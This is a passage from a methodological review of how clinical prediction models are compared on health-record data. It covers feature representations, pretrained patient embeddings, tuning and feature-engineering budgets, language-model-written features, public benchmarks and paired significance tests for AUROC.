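The true ceiling depends on the variables, not the model, so it is the same in every row. The estimates range from 0.567 to 0.623 because a model that misses part of the pattern predicts risks too close to 50%, which lowers its estimate. Boosting's estimate was still rising with more training data, from 0.6196 with three quarters of the data to 0.6225 with all of it, so the researchers call 0.6225 a lower bound.

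A gap near zero also doesn't show that a model has made full use of its inputs. In the blood pressure example, a model that uses only whether pressure is low assigns a risk of 40/50 = 0.8 to patients with low pressure and 60/150 = 0.4 to everyone else. Both risks are correct for their groups. The formula then gives ½(1 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.65, which equals the model's own balanced accuracy, although 0.75 is achievable. Any model with well-calibrated risks will show almost no gap, however much predictive information it misses. The logistic regression above has a gap of only 0.004, yet boosting beats it by 0.021 on the same inputs.

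Chowdhury and colleagues answer a similar worry by pointing to the large gaps of the random forest and the neural network. But the forest ranked patients almost as well as boosting did, so its gap probably comes from badly scaled risks or a poor threshold rather than unused information. The ceiling estimate can also be too high. When the researchers shuffled the outcomes at random, they got an estimate of 0.515, although the true ceiling was 0.5. Three quite different learners all had AUROCs between 0.647 and 0.669, which is better evidence that readmission is hard to predict from these records.

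New variables can raise the limit on predictive performance. In a survey of 10,219 American adults, Chowdhury and colleagues used gradient boosting to predict who had a blood sugar marker in the diabetic range. The AUROC was 0.771 with eight questionnaire variables, 0.785 with 17 body measurements and blood tests, and 0.842 with both sets. The people and the learning algorithm were the same each time, so the gain of 0.057 over the better single set comes from combining the variables. With both sets, the AUROCs of the four learning algorithms differed by at most 0.027.

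### The same measurements in different forms

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, came close to a complete crossed design on real patients. They took 21,877 first intensive care stays of at least 36 hours from MIMIC-III and predicted death in the unit (7.4% of patients) from the first 24 hours. The record held 181 laboratory tests and vital signs under separate database codes. In 2008 the hospital changed its record system, so heart rate has the code 211 before the change and 220045 after it. The researchers prepared the hourly values in four ways:

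- **Raw codes.** All 181 codes stayed separate.
- **Principal components.** A standard statistical method compressed the raw values, with flags for missing data, into 68 weighted sums.
- **Automatic groups.** Software matched the codes' written descriptions to concepts in a medical vocabulary.
- **Clinical groups.** Experts merged the 181 codes into 68 quantities, such as a single heart rate.

They combined these with logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM and GRU-D (a recurrent network designed for series with missing values). They did not run GRU-D on the principal components, because the compressed data have no missing values. The AUROCs are averages over random splits of the patients.

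| Learner | Raw codes | Principal components | Automatic groups | Clinical groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| LSTM | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| GRU-D | 0.81 | not run | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Researchers could draw opposite conclusions from this table depending on which scores they compared. GRU-D scores 0.10 higher than logistic regression on raw codes but 0.02 lower on clinical groups. A paper that compared GRU-D on raw codes with logistic regression on clinical groups would report that GRU-D scored 0.04 lower. Model type matters a great deal on raw codes, where the scores span 0.12, and little on clinical groups, where they span 0.03.

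Expert grouping raised AUROC by 0.14 for both the regression and the LSTM, by 0.04 for the forest and by 0.02 for GRU-D. With raw codes, each quantity is spread over several mostly empty columns, and the model has to learn from the data that two of them both record heart rate, for example. Principal components raised the regression's AUROC by 0.08 and lowered the forest's by 0.05. The components are computed from the raw hourly values, so they cannot have added information. They made the data easier for a linear model to use and discarded information that the forest had been using.

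The results varied between random splits, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.04, so the order of the four learners on clinical groups is uncertain. The researchers tuned three of the learners but kept GRU-D's main settings fixed, which may have lowered its score. They ran the same grid for a second task, predicting a stay of more than three days, and all 15 scores fell between 0.62 and 0.71. Expert grouping helped there too, but by no more than 0.04.

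Two years earlier, Purushotham, Meng and colleagues had come to a more favourable view of raw data in *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (2017; journal version 2018). They predicted death in hospital for about 35,600 adults in MIMIC-III, using each patient's first admission. In one comparison, they gave several learners the 17 variables of the severity score SAPS-II, either as plain numbers or cut into bands. With the first 24 hours of data, logistic regression scored 0.802 with numbers and 0.824 with bands, while gradient boosting scored 0.863 and 0.844. Bands discard detail, but they let a regression give extra risk to both very low and very high values, as in the blood pressure example. Boosting chooses its own cut-offs, so banding only removed information.

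Their main comparison set a deep network against Super Learner, a weighted combination of about a dozen learners that includes regression, boosting and random forests. It covered three sets of inputs:

| Inputs from the first 24 hours | Gradient boosting | Super Learner | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 SAPS-II variables, cleaned and combined by hand | 0.863 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| The same variables in raw form, as 20 inputs | 0.838 | 0.843 | 0.873 |
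| 135 raw variables, including those 20 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.941 |

The network matched Super Learner on the hand-processed variables and outperformed it by 0.030 on the raw versions of the same variables. Hand processing improved Super Learner's performance by 0.024 but did not improve the network's. Purushotham and colleagues conclude that deep models don't need rule-based processing of clinical variables.

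The design does not fully support a claim about the learner, because the network received hourly values while the learners that cannot handle time series received summary statistics of each series. The network's lead could come from the order and timing of the measurements, which the other learners did not receive. In the last row, going from 20 to 135 raw variables improved the network by 0.068 and Super Learner by 0.023, and it raised the network's AUPRC from 0.48 to 0.79. Such a large gain for one learner is a reason to check that none of the added variables reveals the outcome.

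By contrast, Nestor and colleagues later found, on the same hospital's data, that both of their recurrent networks did better with expert-defined groups than with raw codes. The two studies used different patients, outcomes and networks, so neither refutes the other, but their results don't both fit a general rule that deep models do best on raw records.

### Features learned from other patients

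A network can also produce features for another learner. In *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique For Electronic Health Record*, Steinberg, Jung and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent network on Stanford hospital records covering 3.4 million patients. The network predicted the diagnosis, procedure, drug and test codes for each day in a patient's record from all the earlier days. This step, called pretraining, needs no outcome labels. The researchers then used the network's internal summary of each patient, a list of 400 or 800 numbers they call CLMBR, as features for a simpler learner.

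They compared CLMBR with counts of each code in a patient's record, and with a recurrent network of the same design that learned each outcome from the codes without pretraining. They trained on data through 2015 and tested on predictions from August 2016 to August 2017.

| Outcome | AUROC with counts | Change with CLMBR | Change with the network without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.834 | +0.018 | −0.030 |
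| Stay of seven days or more | 0.783 | +0.009 | −0.013 |
| Transfer to intensive care the next day | 0.792 | +0.045 | +0.039 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.809 | +0.005 | −0.001 |
| Abnormal result on a diabetes test | 0.700 | +0.056 | −0.019 |

The network without pretraining beat the counts on only one outcome, while CLMBR beat them on all five, by 0.005 to 0.056. Since both networks used the same type of architecture and the same codes, most of the difference between the last two columns probably comes from pretraining on the wider patient population. Pretraining teaches the network which codes tend to occur together in other patients. This helps it get closer to the limit that a patient's own record sets on prediction, but does not raise that limit.

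The researchers also trained both logistic regression and gradient boosting on each set of features. On counts, boosting was consistently better, by 4% for readmission and up to 20.7% for death in hospital. On CLMBR features, boosting was no better than logistic regression even with large training samples, and it was often worse with small ones. A likely reason is that the pretrained network had already combined the codes into useful quantities, so a weighted sum was enough, whereas a model trained on counts has to learn those combinations itself.

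A new network can easily beat logistic regression on counts and still fail to beat boosting on the same counts. Steinberg and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the disagreement between earlier studies about how much deep learning helps. CLMBR's advantage shrank as training data grew, from an average of 19% across the outcomes with the smallest training samples to 3.5% with all the data.

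Later work on public data has tested CLMBR against counts again. *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) compared three ways of representing a record: a table of hourly values, a sequence of time-stamped events, and the same events written out as sentences. On MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III, the AUROCs for death in intensive care were:

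- between 0.790 and 0.806 for four neural networks on hourly tables;
- 0.830 for gradient boosting on event counts;
- 0.857 for CLMBR, pretrained on 2.57 million patient records.

Boosting on counts was much better than CLMBR at identifying which of 25 acute conditions a patient had (0.848 against 0.782). With only 16 training examples, CLMBR predicted death better than boosting, but neither did well (0.598 against 0.530). On the benchmark's two tasks from EHRSHOT, a public set of Stanford records, CLMBR was ahead with 16 examples, while boosting was clearly better on one of the tasks with full data.

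This benchmark uses the same patients and splits throughout, but each type of model received only one kind of input, so the design is not crossed. It did not include boosting on the hourly tables, for example. CLMBR's lead over the networks on hourly tables could therefore come from pretraining, the event format or the variables available. By default, the hourly tables left out variables missing more than 90% of the time, while the event models used everything. Changing this threshold alone shifted the hourly models' scores considerably. They did best without the sparsest variables in intensive care, but with all variables on the EHRSHOT tasks.

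The models that read sentences were language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. In predicting death in intensive care, the best of them had an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity at one threshold) of 0.254, and the best of the other models had 0.251. The two are effectively tied, but this is weak evidence of how the much stronger language models available in late 2026 would perform.

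### When deep models win

Deep models tend to perform best when the record contains patterns that nobody has turned into features and there are enough patients to learn those patterns from. Without enough patients, even a rich input may not help. *Comparing Tree-Based, MLP, and CNN Models for ECG-Based Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction* (Ahola, Vehkaoja and Hernesniemi, 2026) predicted sudden cardiac death within two years from routine electrocardiograms, using 460,154 recordings from 22,482 patients, of whom 1,045 died suddenly. A convolutional network, which is designed to find local patterns in signals and images, received the raw waveforms. Three other models received features that a commercial program, 12SL, had computed from the electrocardiograms.

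| Model | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (XGBoost) | 12SL features | 0.796 |
| Plain neural network | 12SL features | 0.792 |
| Gradient boosting (LightGBM) | 12SL features | 0.789 |
| Convolutional network | Raw waveforms | 0.764 |

On the same features, the plain neural network and the two versions of boosting were within 0.007 of each other. Ahola and colleagues conclude that the input mattered more than the type of model, which is a fair reading of the top three rows. The model in the last row differs in both input and architecture, so the 0.032 difference between it and XGBoost can't be attributed to either change alone.

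If the program computes its features from the waveform alone, the waveform contains all the information in those features, so the best possible model on raw waveforms would do at least as well. The convolutional network's lower score would then mean that it failed to extract this information, not that waveforms are less informative. With only 1,045 deaths, the network probably had too few examples to learn what the program's designers had built in. More patients, or pretraining on unlabelled electrocardiograms, might reverse the result.

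*Attention-based neural networks for clinical prediction modelling on electronic health records* (Fridgeirsson, Sontag and Rijnbeek, 2023) compared four deep models with two baselines on a much larger number of patients, using records from Dutch general practices. The baselines were XGBoost and LASSO, a logistic regression whose penalty removes weak features. The best deep model was SARD, a transformer that first learns to imitate the LASSO's predictions and then trains on the real outcomes. All models used age, sex, and diagnosis, drug and procedure codes from the previous year.

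| Outcome | Patients or visits with the outcome | LASSO | XGBoost | Transformer alone | SARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days of a visit | 36,952 | 0.920 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.945 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20,202 | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| Dementia within five years | 4,674 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 0.870 | 0.874 |

SARD beat the better baseline by 0.007 for death and 0.006 for readmission, but trailed it by 0.001 for dementia. Its lead was largest for death, the task with the most cases to learn from, although three tasks are too few to establish a trend. For death, its AUPRC was 0.411, against 0.379 for XGBoost. The transformer without the imitation step scored lower than SARD on every task, so part of SARD's success comes from imitating the simple baseline. The other two deep models, a recurrent network and a graph network, beat neither baseline on readmission or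 dementia.

Fridgeirsson and colleagues then repeated the comparison with fewer features, which is directly relevant to the claim for compact deep models. The full sets had between 1,748 and 2,303 features. For each task, the researchers kept only the 200 or 20 features with the largest LASSO coefficients and refitted the two baselines and three of the deep models. Using fewer features hardly affected dementia prediction, worsened readmission prediction moderately and worsened death prediction most. For readmission and death, the baselines' performance dropped more than the deep models', even though LASSO had selected the features.

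This is the same kind of interaction as in the invented table, where the network's lead is larger with compact inputs. It suggests that papers will tend to report a bigger advantage for deep learning when they give every model a short list of variables than when they give every model the full record. Fridgeirsson and colleagues think this may explain some of the larger gains in earlier papers.

On every task, the best score came from the full feature set, and the researchers advise using more features where they are available. A compact network can therefore be the best model for 20 variables and still score lower than a model that uses the whole record. The researchers also excluded laboratory results and other measurements to avoid handling missing values, but they think including them could improve the deep models considerably.

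## How much effort went into each model: tuning and feature engineering budgets

In a crossed design, every learner gets the same patients and features, but the team still decides how much effort to put into each combination. Nestor and colleagues, for example, tuned GRU-D less than their other learners. Models can differ in their tuning budget, the effort put into searching for good settings, or in their feature engineering budget, the effort put into their inputs.

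### Units of effort

Researchers can measure tuning and feature engineering budgets in hours of expert work, candidate features tried, settings tried, computing time or, when a language model writes the features, calls to that model. These units are hard to convert into one another. A clinician may need an hour to design one good feature, while a computer can generate thousands of poor ones in that time.

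Most papers report only the number of features in the final model, which is a poor measure of the effort behind it. A short program can compute all 714 features used by Harutyunyan and colleagues. In the study by Nestor and colleagues, experts merged 181 database codes into 68 clinical quantities, so the extra work reduced the number of inputs.

Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, rebuilt expert solutions to ten competitions on Kaggle, a website where companies post prediction problems and rank the entries on hidden test data. The experts' feature engineering reduced the number of columns in five of the ten datasets, in one case from 4,992 to 1,420, and increased it in the other five, in one case from 9 to 315.

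A model's final feature count also omits candidates that the team tried and dropped. Two recent methods use a language model to write features for patient records, at very different scales. In each of five rounds, *FeatEHR-LLM* (Karami, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) requests five functions per variable and five for each of 20 clinical questions. With 35 variables, that allows up to (35 + 20) × 5 × 5 = 1,375 candidate functions. *MedFeat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) requests two proposals in each of three rounds and keeps at most one per round.

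### What a search is worth

Suppose a team tries n random settings for a model, and the resulting AUROCs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. If F(v) is the chance that one setting scores below v, then F(v)ⁿ is the chance that all n settings do, which is also the chance that the best score is below v. The team can use this distribution to calculate the average best score for any n.

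| Settings tried | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.032 |

A team that reports the best of 100 settings for its network and a single random setting for the baseline can expect a lead of 0.025 even when the two learners are equally good. That is most of the 0.030 gap in the invented comparison of cohorts A and B. Each tenfold increase in trials adds less to the lead than the one before. The calculation probably exaggerates the lead, because a library's default settings are usually better than a random draw and real scores have an upper limit.

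Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, turned this reasoning into a way of reporting results. They plot the expected best validation score against the number of trials, using only the scores a team already has from its search. If the team tried B random settings and the sorted scores are v₁ to v_B, the estimate for n trials is

expected best of n = Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ].

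The bracketed term is the chance that the i-th score is the highest of n draws. Suppose five settings scored 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.85. The expected best of one trial is their mean, 0.822. For two trials the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best is 0.832. For five trials it is 0.843, which is below the 0.85 the team found because the formula draws with replacement and can miss the best setting. The formula also assumes independent random draws, so it doesn't apply to settings that a researcher adjusted by hand after seeing earlier results.

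Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression with a convolutional network at sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment, running 50 random tuning trials for each model. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and the network did with more. The network's best accuracy was 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression. A paper could therefore have truthfully reported either model as better, depending on the number of trials.

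They also estimated how much tuning earlier papers had needed to reach their published scores. In one comparison of four models, the simplest baseline needed about two trials and the newly proposed model about 20. All four improved substantially on their published scores with a large budget, and the ranking changed with the budget. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), which analyzes the same method, notes that in general a small model may outperform a bigger one on a small budget but do worse on a large one.

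Readers rarely have enough information to check how much effort went into each model. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) notes that the number of experiments usually goes unreported, so different teams' results are not directly comparable. *Machine Learning Models for Parkinson Disease*, a review of 113 studies, found that 44 (38.9%) did not report how they tuned their models and another 31 (27.4%) tuned them ad hoc. Only five of the 44 used a form of regression with few or no settings to adjust.

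### Real improvement and lucky selection

The best validation score is high partly because the setting is good and partly because it happened to suit the validation patients. Suppose scores vary across settings with a standard deviation of 0.01, and half of the variance comes from real differences between settings and half from chance. If both parts are normally distributed, half of the expected gain is real. The best of 100 settings then looks 0.025 better than average on the validation patients but is only about 0.0125 better on new ones.

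Testing the chosen setting on untouched patients removes the part of the tuning gain that came from luck. The real improvement remains, and a baseline with a single random setting had no opportunity for it, so a clean test set does not correct for unequal tuning effort. If the team chooses among settings by their test scores, the reported result includes the gain from luck as well.

Tuning sometimes makes a model worse. In a large reanalysis of tuning benchmarks, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 10% of cases the selected setting did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. The effect was usually mild. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) raises the same concern about preprocessing choices, which researchers also adjust until the score improves. It notes that the harm may appear only after many trials and that there is no agreed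 remedy.

The same applies to features. A team that tests 1,000 candidates and keeps those that raise the validation score has had 1,000 chances to raise it by luck, even if it tuned the learner only once. Zhang and colleagues use the validation patients both to choose features and to measure which existing features matter, and they score the final model once on a separate test set. Their six proposals leave little room for selecting features by luck.

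### What expert features add

Tschalzev and colleagues measured the effects of tuning and feature engineering separately for seven learners. They gave every learner the same standard preprocessing and tested it with default settings and again after trying 100 settings. Then they added the features from a top-ranked competition entry for each dataset and tuned again. The scores below are average leaderboard positions over the ten datasets, where 0.9 means the model outranked about 90% of the entries.

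| Learner | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned, with expert features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.742 | 0.787 | 0.885 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.432 | 0.677 | 0.901 |
| LightGBM (gradient boosting) | 0.462 | 0.622 | 0.849 |
| MLP-PLR (neural network) | 0.484 | 0.603 | 0.820 |
| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 0.495 | 0.594 | 0.809 |
| GRANDE (neural network built from trees) | 0.385 | 0.519 | 0.808 |
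| ResNet (neural network) | 0.407 | 0.444 | 0.623 |

With default settings, CatBoost is far ahead. Tuning cuts its lead over XGBoost from 0.31 to 0.11, and expert features remove it. CatBoost already computes some features internally, such as counts and outcome averages for each category, so it gains less when experts supply similar ones. A reader who compared the models on standard preprocessing would therefore credit CatBoost's learning algorithm with a gain that comes partly from its built-in feature engineering.

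Expert features helped all seven learners, including the neural networks, which is evidence against the idea that networks learn such features on their own. With ResNet excluded, expert features also narrowed the gap between the best and worst learners from 0.27 to 0.09. Six of the seven learners gained more from features than from tuning, but XGBoost gained about as much from tuning (0.245) as from features (0.224).

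None of the ten datasets contains patient records, and most come from finance. A large rise on a crowded leaderboard can correspond to a tiny change in score. Tschalzev and colleagues were unable to repeat the runs, so the 0.016 difference between XGBoost and CatBoost in the last column means little. The feature engineering budget is larger than any one team's, because the researchers took their features from an entry near the top of each competition, selected from a field of at least 1,000 participants.

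### Features written by language models

Zhang and colleagues tested features written by a language model on seven clinical prediction tasks from three databases. Their program, MedFeat, fits a prediction model and measures how much each feature contributes. It then prompts the language model with a few features, chosen at random with a preference for influential ones, and a description of the patterns the prediction model can't find by itself. The prompt requests curves and interactions for logistic regression, and summaries across many columns for boosting. The language model writes code for a new feature, which the program tests on the validation patients.

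Predicting readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital was the hardest task. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.576 on the recorded variables and 0.598 with MedFeat's added features. Boosting without added features scored lower, at 0.587 in the main results and 0.576 in the paper's text. But boosting's scores had a standard deviation of 0.017 across random splits, and features from OCTree, a rival language-model method, raised its AUROC to 0.606, so regression was ahead only when boosting had no added features.

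The win also depended on tuning. These scores come from default settings. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the tests with a budget of 400 tuning trials per model. These are the averages over the seven tasks:

| Model | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.719 | 0.722 |
| Logistic regression with MedFeat's features | 0.735 | 0.730 |
| Boosting | 0.694 | 0.748 |
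| Boosting with MedFeat's features | 0.713 | 0.753 |

Without tuning, plain regression beats plain boosting by 0.025, and regression with the new features beats it by 0.041. After tuning, plain boosting beats both regressions. Tuning improved boosting by 0.054 and regression by only 0.003, probably because boosting has eleven settings to adjust and regression has one. Tuning also shrank the gain from the new features, from 0.019 to 0.005 for boosting and from 0.016 to 0.008 for regression. A paper could therefore conclude that a simple model with good features beats boosting if it reported only the untuned results, or the opposite if it reported only the tuned ones.

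Karami and colleagues found larger gains, but over a simpler baseline. They fitted boosting to the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each variable, then added features written by a language model, which raised the average AUROC over eight intensive care tasks by 0.030. But tsfresh, a program that computes standard time-series features without clinical knowledge, raised it by 0.021 and did better than the language model on one task. The language model's own contribution was therefore closer to 0.009. Much of the gain seems to come from having many candidate features. The average AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.792 when the researchers asked for one function per prompt instead of five, and to 0.822 when they ran one round instead of five.

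Features that take little work to build weaken a common argument for deep models, which is that they save a team months of manual work. The most direct test of this is in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (Demirel, Shi and colleagues, 2026). A language model read the records of 40 patients and wrote instructions for what to extract from a record, such as the last three sodium results and any drugs that affect sodium, then applied them to every patient's record. On 15 tasks from EHRSHOT, the public set of Stanford records, the extracted information gave an average AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.725 for CLMBR-T, a version of the pretrained CLMBR network.

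These results are not clear evidence that features beat deep learning, because the main version of the method uses a large neural network to turn the extracted text into numbers before fitting a regression. A version that feeds a plain table to boosting did worse with few training patients but nearly caught up when trained on all of them, and it was the best method for predicting laboratory results. CLMBR-T remained ahead on operational outcomes such as transfer to intensive care (0.818 against 0.786).

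Human effort is far more expensive than machine effort. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), which evaluated an AI assistant for doctors, clinicians spent 919 hours writing 1,646 scoring guides, about 34 minutes each. A language model wrote 823 for about $14. Scoring guides are not features, but writing either means turning clinical knowledge into explicit rules. At that price, a team can no longer justify a weak baseline by saying that good features take too long to build.

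Some manual work remains. Zhang and colleagues started from tidy tables of 16 to 41 columns, and Karami and colleagues used existing pipelines for two of their four databases, so neither study measures the work of turning raw hospital records into usable tables. Someone also has to check the features. Karami and colleagues recommend review by clinicians because plausible but wrong definitions can slip through. *DoctorAgents* (2026), in which agents refine both the features and the rest of the modelling pipeline, used another language model to judge whether the features made clinical sense. This saves hours of review but doesn't show that a doctor would agree with the model's judgments.

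Cost also depends on when a method calls the language model. MedFeat calls it only while building the features, so the cost does not grow with the number of patients. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes a system that makes five calls for every patient and costs about $0.099 per prediction, compared with less than a millionth of a dollar for classical models. Demirel and colleagues' main method also calls the language model for every patient, to apply the instructions to each record. In another version, a second model wrote a program that applies the instructions without further calls. The average AUROC stayed close to that of the main method, but the AUPRC fell from 0.459 to 0.437.

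### Rules for making effort equal

Researchers who want a fair comparison have several rules to choose from, and each has a drawback.

Giving every model the same number of tuning trials is the easiest rule to follow and report, but it searches some models' settings more thoroughly than others'. In the MedFeat experiments, 400 trials covered the regression's one hyperparameter densely but boosting's eleven only sparsely. Dodge and colleagues add that the search ranges for well-known models reflect years of other people's experience, which trial counts leave out. They conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair.

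An equal-hours rule accounts for differences in time per trial. In the sentiment experiment, one regression took 1.56 seconds to train on a laptop processor and one network took 39 seconds on a graphics card, so ten network trials took as long as 250 regressions. But the hardware differed, and the extra regressions would have helped little once the score had levelled off. Hours of human work are even harder to equate, because a team that invented a network gets more out of an hour spent on it than an hour spent on clinical features. The rule also ignores earlier work, such as the pretraining of CLMBR-T or the design of the commercial program that computed Ahola's electrocardiogram features.

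Another rule is to compare methods by their best scores. This suits the question of what a learner can do in principle, but nobody knows when a method has reached its best. Karami and colleagues got higher scores with five rounds than with one, and did not report where the improvement stops. Tschalzev and colleagues used competition leaderboards as an outside reference for the best achievable score, but most clinical tasks have no leaderboard. Reaching the best score may also take an effort that no one will repeat. *A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance of Cox proportional hazards* left the machine learning models at default settings because tuning them throughout 1,000 repetitions of each scenario was not feasible.

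The last rule is to allow as much tuning and feature engineering as a hospital could afford. It fits a hospital that must choose between two complete systems, but the answer differs between hospitals and changes as prices fall. It also depends on who does the work, because work that is too expensive for one hospital can be cheap when many share the result. For example, Zhang and colleagues added features that MedFeat had built on American intensive care data to a boosting model for Oxford hospital patients, and the AUROC rose in all five runs, by 0.004 to 0.047.

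The choice of rule matters less when the model with the smaller budget wins because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, giving that model a bigger budget would not reverse the result. A model that wins with the larger budget may have won because of it. A team can therefore make its claim for a new model much stronger by giving the baseline at least as much effort, in every unit it can measure. Where that isn't possible, the team can plot each model's expected score against the number of trials, so that readers can apply whichever rule suits their question.

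### The practical case for few inputs

A compact model can be the better choice for a hospital even if it scores slightly lower, because every variable a model needs has to be collected and may be missing. Suppose each variable is available for 98% of patients, independently of the others. A model with eight variables then has complete inputs for 85% of patients, and one with 100 variables for 13%. In practice, missing values tend to cluster in the same patients, so the difference would be smaller, and many models can run with values missing. Still, each missing value has to be estimated or flagged as missing, and a new site may not record some variables at all.

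Some variables are also expensive or uncomfortable to collect. A monitor records heart rate anyway, but a laboratory test needs a blood sample and staff time. In the diabetes survey of Chowdhury and colleagues, adding body measurements and blood tests to a short questionnaire raised the AUROC by 0.071. The tests may be worth it for a hospital, while a postal screening programme could reasonably accept the lower score.

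Installing a model also takes more work when it uses more variables, because someone has to find each one in the hospital's record system, check its units and notice when its code changes. Computing more features from the same variables doesn't add to this work. A regression with 714 features from 17 variables needs the same 17 connections to the record system as a recurrent network that reads those variables directly.

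Any learner can take a short list of variables, so the practical case for few inputs does not favour deep learning in particular. Fridgeirsson and colleagues did find that deep models lost less performance than boosting when the list was short, which is a modest point in favour of deep models. Language models may also help to build simpler alternatives. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), agents propose rules based on routine measurements, and statistical tests on patient data determine which rules enter a checklist. The checklist then scores patients without the language model.

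### What a paper should record

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen language-processing papers from 2018. While 74% reported at least some of the best settings, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. The settings allow a reader to refit the model, but only the trials and ranges show how much searching produced them. A clinical paper that compares models should give the following for every model, including the baseline:

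- the variables it needs, the candidate features the team tried and the number it kept;
- who designed the features, and roughly how many hours they and any clinical reviewers spent;
- the settings searched, their ranges, the search method and the number of trials;
- the hardware and the total computing time, including runs that the team discarded;
- for features written by a language model, its name and version, the prompts, the number of calls and the cost, with costs for building the model separate from costs per patient;
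- the validation scores of all trials or a curve of expected best score, not only the winner's score;
- which patients the team used to choose features and settings, and how many times it looked at the test set.

If a team copied a baseline's score from an earlier paper, it should say so and include whatever that paper reported about its tuning and feature engineering budget.

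## Public benchmarks and competitions with shared test patients

A public benchmark lets each team run the method it knows best, whereas in a crossed design one team has to be good at every method it tests. The benchmark's organisers publish the patient data, the prediction times, the outcome labels and a fixed division into training, validation and test sets.

When models share a split of this kind, differences in patients or outcome definition cannot explain a gap between their scores. The gap can still come from the features, the learner, the effort spent on each model or the use of outside data. On the EHRSHOT records, for example, CLMBR has the benefit of pretraining, while a boosting model starts from a few thousand training patients. Benchmarks also differ in how much of the record they provide. If the organisers supply 17 prepared variables, teams mainly compare learners, because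 there is little room for feature engineering. If they supply the full record, teams compare whole systems, including how each one builds its features.

### What testing on the same patients gains

Suppose two models have AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.83, each with a standard error of 0.01. If each model had its own test patients, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.0141,

which gives z = 0.02/0.0141 = 1.4. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 16% of the time. If both models were tested on the same patients and their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.8 across resampled test sets, the standard error would be

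√(0.01² + 0.01² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0063,

and z would be 3.2, which chance would produce about 0.2% of the time. Without the pairing, a team would need five times as many test patients for the same precision. Two similar models on similar features tend to have a higher correlation than 0.8, and two very different ones a lower correlation.

The usual paired test for AUROCs is DeLong's, from 1988. For each patient who died, it takes the share of survivors whom the model ranks below that patient. For each survivor, it takes the share of deaths ranked above. The average of either set of shares is the AUROC. Let d be a patient's share under the new model minus the share under the old one. With m deaths and n survivors, the standard error of the difference between the AUROCs is

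√(variance of d among deaths / m + variance of d among survivors / n).

In the earlier example of ten invented patients, a model ordered 17 of 21 pairs correctly. Suppose a new model gives the three patients who died risks of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.25, gives the two highest-risk survivors 0.50 and 0.30 as before, and gives the other five survivors risks below 0.25. It orders 19 pairs correctly, so the AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.90. The values of d are 0, 1/7 and 1/7 among the deaths, and 1/3, 0, 1/3, 0, 0, 0 and 0 among the survivors. The standard error of the difference is 0.078 and z is 1.2. If the same two AUROCs came from separate groups of patients, the standard error would be 0.196. Ten patients are too few for the test to be reliable, but the calculation is the same for larger groups.

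A paired bootstrap, the kind of resampling Harutyunyan and colleagues used, also works for the AUPRC and other measures. A permutation test instead swaps the two models' predictions for randomly chosen patients to see how large a difference arises when the labels "old" and "new" are assigned at random.

All these tests need both models' predictions for each patient. A team that copies another model's score from a leaderboard doesn't have that model's predictions, so it can't run a paired test even though the patients are the same. The tests also compare two fitted models, not the methods that produced them. If a network's score varies between training runs, a significant lead in one run may disappear in another.

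### From one hospital's benchmark to shared cohort rules

Sheikhalishahi and colleagues moved the four tasks of the MIMIC-III benchmark from one hospital's records to eICU, a database covering 208 American hospitals. The tasks were to predict death in hospital, remaining length of stay, 25 groups of diagnoses, and decompensation, defined as death within the next 24 hours. They kept 73,718 adults with at least 15 records.

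For predicting death in hospital from 24 hours of data, the severity score APACHE had an AUROC of 0.773, logistic regression 0.800, a one-layer neural network 0.825, and the recurrent network 0.837. The one-layer network therefore achieved about two thirds of the recurrent network's gain over logistic regression. The researchers published their code but evaluated the models by five-fold cross-validation, so there is no single test set. A later team must recreate the same five folds to compare its predictions with theirs patient by patient.

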